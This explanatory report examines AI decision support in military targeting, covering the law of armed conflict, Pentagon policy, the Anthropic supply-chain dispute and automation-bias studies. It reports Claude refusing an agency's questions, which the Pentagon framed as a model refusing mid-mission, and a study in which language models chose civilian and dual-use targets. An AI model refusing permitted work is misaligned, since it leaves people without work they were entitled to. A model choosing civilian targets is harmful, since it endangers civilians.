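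Saving minutes can also be a mistake when the evidence is unclear. *From Sensor to Shooter* noted in 2002 that ambiguous data makes targeting decisions take longer. Software can gather that data faster, but getting a blurred image of a truck sooner doesn't make it clearer. If a second drone could get a better view in fifteen minutes, waiting for it may be worth more than the time the software saved.

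The case for speed is clearest in air defence. A missile that travels one kilometre per second and appears on radar 60 kilometres away will arrive in a minute. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which the United States deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if operators turn that function on. Summers considers automated air defences the closest precedent for AI in targeting, but stresses that they operate within narrow limits that people set in advance. An object diving towards a ship at three times the speed of sound is also easy to identify, and waiting could kill the crew. A man in a house is much harder to identify and rarely poses such an immediate threat.

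Even in air defence, haste can be disastrous. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. O'Connor writes that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. The case supports automating some of the crew's work, because software might have helped them read the airliner's course correctly. It also shows that people can make fatal mistakes when they believe they have only minutes to act.

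### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine is the main wartime example in the argument for speed, but the evidence from there is stronger for drones than for targeting software. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue of the US Army called the war Maven's "laboratory", according to Vision of Humanity. Ukraine's version of Maven gave commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield but lacked the most advanced functions and precise targeting data. Ukraine also has its own battlefield software, Delta. Neither Vision of Humanity nor Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report how much time Maven or Delta saved.

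Drones caused 96 percent of Russia's 35,551 battlefield casualties in March 2026, according to a count reported by Vision of Humanity. Outsiders can't easily verify such numbers during a war, but drones have clearly become Ukraine's main weapon. AI helps some of them lock onto a target and fly the last few hundred metres on their own, which makes Russian defences such as radio jamming less effective. This mainly increases the chance of a hit and does little to speed up the decision to attack. Deputy Defence Minister Yuriy Myronenko says that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet, although Ukraine has "partially implemented" autonomy in some devices. Ukraine's experience therefore supports buying drones that can cope with jamming much more than it supports shortening the review of a planned strike on a building.

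Advocates of faster targeting also often cite claims about Russia and China. Vision of Humanity reports that Russia has upgraded its Lancet attack drone with an onboard module that recognises objects and can choose targets from preset categories. In 2024, the Chinese arms maker Norinco displayed a brigade of AI-controlled vehicles and drones, and in January 2026 a Chinese broadcast showed one soldier operating 200 drones. Ross Coffman, a retired American lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all want to replace human decision-makers with AI.

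The evidence for these claims varies. Lancets have made more than 4,000 strikes since July 2022, but that total doesn't show how often a drone chose its own target. The Chinese examples come from an air show and a broadcast, both meant to impress, and Task & Purpose gives no evidence for Coffman's statement. China is also experimenting with decision support systems, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, and these would be a closer match for Maven than a drone swarm is.

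Even if all the claims are true, they don't justify speeding up every decision. A swarm of 200 drones would require very fast defences, and in a war with China, American forces would have to find many mobile launchers quickly. But neither is a reason for an officer to spend two minutes instead of ten on a warehouse that cannot move. Summers accepts that the West has to match its rivals' abilities, but he thinks democracies will never outdo authoritarian states in the unrestrained use of force and should not try. The Pentagon is still looking for more speed and reach, and has set up a new cell to design long-range targeting and strike processes, Defense Daily reports.

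### The strategic cost of fast strikes

Summers mainly worries that a fast, lawful strike can still be a mistake. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike lawfully, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Summers imagines a commander who is responsible for scores of coalition deaths and is staying in a compound near an important cultural site. The commander is also in talks with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and he is now preparing to leave for an unknown destination. Striking him would be legal, but it would almost certainly end the talks.

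Software gives the officer more time to think about this if it finds the commander sooner, but if it finds him minutes before he leaves, she has very little time to decide whether to take an opportunity she would not otherwise have had. She may not even know about the talks, because governments tell few people about a secret channel and are unlikely to enter it in a targeting database. Waiting is also risky, since the commander could escape and kill more people. Most targets, such as radar sites, have no bearing on peace talks, so the example supports a slower process for politically sensitive targets more than it supports slowing down all targeting.

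Feldstein's broader criticism of the Iran war is that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July 2026, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, concludes that airpower in the campaign was essential but insufficient (Schmitt 2026, in *Strategic Attack on Iran*).

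The number of targets struck was evidently a poor measure of progress, although slower strikes might have left Iran with more missiles, and it would be unfair to blame targeting software for failing to end a war. Once a force has hit most of the targets worth hitting, producing proposals faster is of little use and may lead staff to put forward weaker ones. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which only copies existing military tasks can speed up errors based on unchallenged assumptions. He thinks militaries have to assess the effects of their strikes to know whether the tools are making things better or worse. A headquarters racing to the next 300 targets may not have time for that assessment.

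### Speed outside targeting

The military may gain more from speeding up work other than targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that decision support software could improve several such processes as much as Maven improved the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting. One is ammunition supply. Artillery units that find targets faster also run out of shells faster, so faster targeting helps little if resupply comes a day late. Another is air mission planning, which still takes about 72 hours for each day of flying. Halving that would save 36 hours, compared with the ten minutes saved by removing the officer's review in the earlier example.

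Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe tools that do not exist, so these gains are still hypothetical. They expect building the software to be easier than obtaining the data, since many units keep the necessary information in slides and spreadsheets of their own design. Mistakes in logistics can also lead to deaths, for example if a battery under attack receives the wrong shells, but staff can often notice a wrong delivery and send another truck.

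## Who makes the final decision, and what do law and policy require?

In American practice, a commander with engagement authority makes the final decision on a strike and is accountable for it. The commander seldom reviews the raw evidence, because analysts, targeting officers and lawyers have already prepared the decision. Lyngaas found that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. Pentagon policy adds a standard for autonomous weapons, but that standard doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

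### The people behind one approval

Suppose an analyst concludes that the enemy stores missile parts in a car workshop next to a block of flats. The analyst writes up the evidence, and other intelligence staff vet the target by checking whether the evidence supports that conclusion. A targeting officer works out what a strike would achieve, which weapon to use, and where and when it should hit. A military lawyer in the command, called a judge advocate, advises whether the plan complies with the law and with the rules of engagement, which are the orders that govern when a force may attack. The commander then approves the strike, refuses it or sends the plan back with questions.

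The judge advocate, a military lawyer, can advise against a strike but cannot veto it. Few commanders would want to go ahead against that advice, because they might have to explain the decision to an investigator. The lawyer also relies on the analyst's file, so if it mistakes a taxi repair shop for a military target, she may give sound advice on the wrong facts. She can still ask where the claim came from and when someone last confirmed it. Lyngaas writes that the commander or the commander's advisers must know where intelligence comes from, whether or not AI curated it.

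Software can increase the number of proposed targets much faster than a military can train lawyers to review them. General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command before Admiral Brad Cooper, said in April 2026 that the command had built a system able to handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. With ten lawyers on duty around the clock, each target would get about 14 minutes of one lawyer's time.

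### Three checks before a strike

The first check is positive identification. American rules of engagement commonly require "reasonable certainty" that a target is lawful, but don't define that as a percentage. For the workshop, the analyst needs good evidence that this is the right building and that the enemy still uses it as a store.

Staff also compare the coordinates with the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as hospitals, schools, mosques and embassies. Computers do this well, but only for places someone has entered. If a clinic moved into the workshop's upper floor last month and nobody updated the list, the comparison will miss the clinic. A listed place can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, and staff then need approval to take it off the list.

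The collateral damage estimate takes more work. The method that the Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribe leads staff through five questions, in substance:

1. Can we positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could another weapon or method reduce the harm and still achieve the aim?
4. If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
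5. Is that harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

Staff answer the fourth question with arithmetic. In simplified form:

$$\text{expected casualties} = \text{floor area affected} \times \text{people per square metre} \times \text{casualty factor}$$

The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the weapon would probably kill or injure. Suppose the blast would reach 200 square metres of the flats, the factor is 0.5, and the planners' tables give 0.04 people per square metre at night. The estimate is then four casualties. At midday, when most residents are out, a density of 0.01 gives an estimate of one. But if families fleeing another district have tripled the number of residents, the commander would still see a night-time estimate of four when it should be twelve. The method also leaves out unexpected passers-by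 and secondary explosions, which could be a serious omission for a building full of missile parts.

Commanders can set a number of expected civilian deaths above which someone more senior has to decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the threshold was 30, and the decision went to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Requiring senior approval adds accountability, but The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved.

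### "Could we" and "should we"

In British practice, a legal adviser asks whether the force could strike and a policy adviser asks whether it should, as in Dan Summers's example of the commander in ceasefire talks. An American commander has to consider both questions together herself.

American headquarters also have political advisers, and a US commander can refuse a lawful strike on policy grounds. The British arrangement makes the second question harder to skip because it assigns someone to ask it.

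### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict applies to a strike whatever technology the force uses. Many of its detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. Four of the treaty's duties are directly relevant to the workshop, and each requires some judgment about the circumstances.

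| Duty | What software can supply | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Location, labels and recorded activity | Whether the workshop's present use makes it a military objective |
| Proportionality | An estimate of civilian casualties | Whether that harm is excessive for the advantage expected |
| Feasible precautions | More images, other weapons and other times | Whether another check is worth the delay |
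| Doubt resolved in favour of civilian status | Gaps and conflicts between sources | Whether enough doubt remains to treat the workshop as civilian |

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A workshop might qualify on Monday but not on Thursday, after the enemy has emptied it and left for good. Software can report that trucks left on Wednesday, but somebody has to decide whether their departure means the workshop is no longer a military objective.

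Proportionality is the rule that depends most on judgment. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", but the treaty doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Four civilian casualties might be excessive for destroying a shelf of spare tyres but not for destroying the guidance units of missiles that hit a city every night. Software can estimate the number of casualties, but it can't establish how many would be justified to destroy the guidance units. Lyngaas reports that the technology is not ready to make this judgment, and that experts think people should never hand it over.

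The duty of precaution falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the staff as well as the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. What is feasible depends partly on the available tools. If Maven can show an officer three more images of the workshop within a minute, she has a weaker excuse for skipping them than an officer who would need a day to get them. Faster software may therefore increase how much checking the law requires.

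The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. It applies a similar presumption to objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. It doesn't define how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the information reasonably available. A detection model's confidence score can't resolve the legal doubt about the workshop, because that doubt concerns what happens inside it.

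Lawyers assess these decisions by what the commander could reasonably have known at the time, so a strike that kills the wrong people isn't necessarily unlawful. Gary Corn, the former Joint Chiefs legal adviser, told Lyngaas that investigators of the strike on an Iranian elementary school would ask whether it was "reasonable or unreasonable" to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. A program's known weaknesses therefore matter legally. If a command has seen its model fail in snow, it will struggle to defend relying on it alone in snow. Ignorance is also a poor defence for a command that never measured the model's errors, because it has a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

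### What the United States accepts

The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it. President Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that he would not seek ratification, partly because he thought the treaty would protect irregular fighters who hide among civilians. Iran and Israel have not ratified it either, so the treaty itself did not bind any of the three countries in the 2026 war.

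They were still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as custom, but not every detail of the protocol's wording. It differed most clearly over cases of doubt, where the Pentagon's 2015 law of war manual denied that customary law presumed civilian status.

In July 2023, the Pentagon revised the manual to say that commanders must presume people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is much closer to the protocol, but "indicates" sets no particular level of certainty. An officer looking at a box labelled "weapons store" would have to decide whether the label and any evidence behind it are enough to overcome the presumption.

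### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats argued at the UN in 2018 that no single level suits every weapon. That argument has some merit, because a ship's crew under missile attack has far less time to decide than a staff planning to bomb a workshop.

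The phrase does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander could exercise her judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, and then release a drone that finds and attacks an enemy radar by itself. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before the force may use them. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need, and the directive exempts some weapons, including supervised defenses against incoming missiles.

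A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That may accurately describe practice so far, but it is misleading as a description of the directive, which sets out how the Pentagon can approve autonomous weapons.

The directive's scope is a bigger problem for control over the kill chain. It governs weapons, so the senior reviews don't apply to decision support software, even if that software proposes every target in a campaign. One argument for leaving such software out is that a rule covering every tool that informs a strike would also cover maps and spreadsheets. Another is that, according to the same official, responsibility for any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command.

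Oddly, a drone that attacks only radars in an empty desert normally needs two senior reviews, while a program that proposes thousands of buildings in a city as targets needs neither. Decision-support programs are still subject to the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which call for staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment". But these principles are too general to determine how many proposals one officer may review in an hour or what the screen has to show her.

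The 2023 version of the directive was still in effect in May 2026, according to Lyngaas, but it may soon change. The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would order updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports.

### "Any lawful use"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 focused on removing obstacles to using AI. It named seven priority projects, including Agent Network, and aimed to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth also directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid a lawful use. Because the law sets no explicit limits on AI's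 role in the kill chain, the clause leaves most limits to the Pentagon's own policies, which it can change.

Anthropic rejected the clause. The military was using its Claude models on classified networks under a $200 million contract. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop these restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

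The Pentagon questioned whether Claude would be reliable in war. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. Commanders do need to know beforehand what their software will do, but the parties could also have met that need by agreeing on a precise list of excluded uses.

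Amodei also argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Corn saw the dispute as one about haste, and told Lyngaas that the Pentagon's approach was to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

Two courts have reached different results because Hegseth relied on two statutes. On 27 August 2026, a federal district court in California set aside the designation he made under the first. That statute requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not qualify, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

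On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under the second statute, a 2018 procurement security law. This law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive was irrelevant. Judge Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

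Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. The exclusion remains in effect in the meantime.

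The rulings concern procurement law, so neither determines how much a person must do before a strike. Anthropic's restriction would not have settled that either, because it applied to fully autonomous weapons. Lyngaas's sources said that in the Iran war Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders, which is decision support even if the commander spends only seconds on each target.

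### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress may put the Pentagon's standard into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would bar the military from using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The bill would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a separate ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but the bill does not include it.

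The draft goes further than the directive by listing what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a new repository would collect failures and near misses. The records could be especially useful for decision support. If the strike on the workshop turned out to be a mistake, investigators could use them to see why the software proposed it and whether a reviewer could have noticed the error.

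Whether Maven would have to keep such records depends on which systems the final law covers. The committee's provisions address military AI as well as autonomous weapons. Part of the text comes from a narrower bill, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. That bill defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, so it would not cover Maven in its current role.

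Kelly's bill also supplied the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which it defines as an ability that a human must have. The definition helps because responsibility could otherwise mean only that somebody takes the blame. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to a fear of civilian casualties "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Naming a commander would address that fear, but the commander might not have had the time or information to prevent the casualties.

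Enforcement may be difficult because the draft assigns testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

None of these provisions was law by late November 2026. The House narrowly passed its version of the bill in July, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version that month to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported in November that a final text was being negotiated, so the AI provisions could still be changed or dropped.

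### The UN talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

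Countries accepted the weak wording to reach agreement. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so the experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

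Under the consensus rule, any one of the convention's 128 parties can block the result. Supporters of a treaty could instead go through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In one of its committees in October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations. States used the General Assembly to pursue the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state joined it. Similarly, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the United States, Russia and Israel, whose militaries' conduct matters most here, if they refused to join.

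Even a strong treaty from these talks would probably leave out most of the software in the kill chain. The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which the experts' draft texts have described as systems that identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots mentioned "AI in the targeting cycle" when she criticised the outcome. The experts could in theory widen their work, but that seems unlikely because they must agree by consensus and have not yet settled the rules for weapons.

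A political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 does cover decision support. States that endorse it promise to use such systems lawfully and to train the people who rely on them, but the declaration is voluntary. If software proposed the workshop and an officer approved the strike after a ten-second look, the attack would fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons. Whether such a brief review was lawful would depend on the older rules about precautions and doubt.

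## Do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

An officer who approves strikes can stop a mistake only if she notices it. In experiments since the 1990s, people have often missed mistakes made by a machine that is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission means acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a fuel tanker that the software has labelled a launcher. An error of omission means missing something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a clinic that nobody has entered in the no-strike list. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the USS Vincennes is an example, because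 the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this and shot it down.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing the same job with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

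The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. The aided students also followed about 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

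The students still followed the aid when it was wrong, even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

But the aid also improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Staff at a headquarters that introduced targeting software could likewise make fewer mistakes in total but more of a kind they rarely made before.

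Professional pilots made similar errors in simulated flights described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the cockpit display gave a false warning of an engine fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down, even though researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. An officer's sincere statement that she always checks the software is therefore weak evidence that she does.

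In these studies, as in targeting, people had to check a machine while busy with something else. But the students had an easier check, because they could glance at a gauge that was never wrong. An analyst who doubts the label "launcher" may have only a blurred image and an old report.

### Friend or enemy in seven seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, on a task closer to targeting. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

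The chance that people changed their answer after an AI suggestion was 20 percent for those who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with some background in it and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that people learn its limits as they gain more.

That is plausible, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for many of them to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested.

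The 2026 study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the same task. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for sex, practice scores and other differences.

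This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish that military training made the difference. The cadets had volunteered, took the test three years after the civilians and knew more about AI. They were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of their practice answers right compared with the civilians' 52 percent, though the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores.

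The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description hardly affected the civilians. Kahn and colleagues view the cadets' response favourably, because officers should trust a tested system more. But the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often as the other one. Officers who respond to such descriptions depend on the supplier or testing office to describe the system honestly.

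The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that people distrust good advice more often than they follow bad advice. That conclusion looks unreliable, because the paper appears to have included trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, where keeping the answer was not a rejection. The cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, so there were roughly 519 trials with advice. The paper scored 516, almost all of them. If it did include matching advice, the rates for following wrong advice are also too low, because they include people who were already wrong and had no right answer to abandon.

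### Simulated strikes with an unreliable adviser

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more alarming result. In the study, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online took part in a simulated drone campaign, after the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

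The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online, where it was worse than chance. A human-like robot was hardly more persuasive than a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box, so the effect probably doesn't depend on a face or a voice.

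Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble military procedures. The participants were not soldiers, and they couldn't look for the missing symbol again, whereas an analyst can replay a video or request another image. On average, they were also less confident in the answers they reversed than in those they kept. The study is better evidence of how people act with only a vague memory and a second opinion than of how often a trained analyst would defer to the machine. Some targeting decisions may be made under similar conditions, for instance when a vehicle has driven out of view and the officer has a minute left to decide.

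Advice can also influence how much civilian harm people accept. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 62 American military cadets who had spent three months in command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians to save soldiers, 30 cadets (about 48 percent) changed their choice. The share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

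No group of cadets answered repeatedly without advice, so some might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. The dilemma also had no correct answer, whereas identifying an aircraft does. But the result matters for proportionality, because an officer whose view of acceptable harm depends on the latest advice offers little protection against bad recommendations.

### Reviewing a paragraph instead of a box

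In the aircraft and drone experiments, the machine gave a single judgment, friend or enemy. A chatbot's answer may contain five claims, one of them wrong, and a reviewer who confirms the first two may assume the rest are right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that language models' conversational style, complex text and many uses make over-reliance harder to measure and reduce.

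*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested publicly available language models in simulated conflicts. The models tended to choose civilian targets and dual-use ones, such as power stations that serve both civilians and the military. The choice of model predicted the legal and moral risk better than any other factor in the study. Because there were no human reviewers, the study can't show how many of these proposals an officer would have stopped, but it does show that a headquarters could make its reviewers' job much harder by picking the wrong model.

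### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

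Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The Patriot's tracking and the equipment that distinguishes friends from enemies were both partly at fault, and established practice favoured the automated settings. A British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms. The Tornado didn't answer the electronic challenge that would have identified it as friendly, probably because its equipment had failed, and the missing reply seemed to confirm the Patriot's mistake.

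The crews were trained soldiers with real weapons, which no experiment can match. But they believed a missile was coming at them, so their situation was more like defending a ship from air attack than planning a strike on a building. Two accidents also can't show how often crews accepted or caught wrong classifications.

### Kabul, August 2021

Human reviewers also make mistakes when no machine has given them wrong information. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. American forces had received intelligence that the next attackers would use a white Corolla.

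Analysts followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. They saw him visit a building they associated with the Islamic State, and later watched men load containers that they took for explosives. Ahmadi was driving colleagues around the city, and the containers held water for his family. Everything the analysts saw was as consistent with an ordinary working day as with a bomb plot, but they interpreted it as a plot because they already suspected one.

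The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published evidence that Ahmadi was an aid worker. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed execution errors, confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication, but found no violation of the law. He also found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss unless someone was looking for it.

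Nobody blamed AI for this strike. It is a good case to compare with an AI-assisted one because real analysts get tired, fear the next attack and are sometimes wrong for eight hours in a row. Having that much time was not enough to save Ahmadi. Software might have helped if it had matched the building to the aid organisation's address. It might also have made things worse by flagging the white Corolla at dawn and adding a confidence score to the analysts' suspicion.

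One strike is not enough to estimate an error rate, however. A fair test would give similar cases to teams with and without the software and count the wrong strikes that each approved. In Skitka's simulator, the team with the aid would have made fewer errors overall but many more on the events that the aid missed.

### What a falling catch rate costs

An invented example shows how reviewers and software combine. Suppose the staff nominate 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the wrong ones stops 30 and lets 20 through. If she catches only 20 percent, she stops 10 and lets 40 through. The general formula is:

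$$\text{wrong targets approved} = \text{nominations} \times \text{share wrong} \times (1 - \text{share caught})$$

| Case | Nominations | Wrong | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Weak review | 1,000 | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| Weak review, ten times the volume | 10,000 | 500 | 20% | 400 |
| Better software, weak review | 1,000 | 25 | 20% | 20 |

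In the third case, the headquarters wrongly approves more targets than in the second only because it processes more of them. The software and the reviewer are no less accurate.

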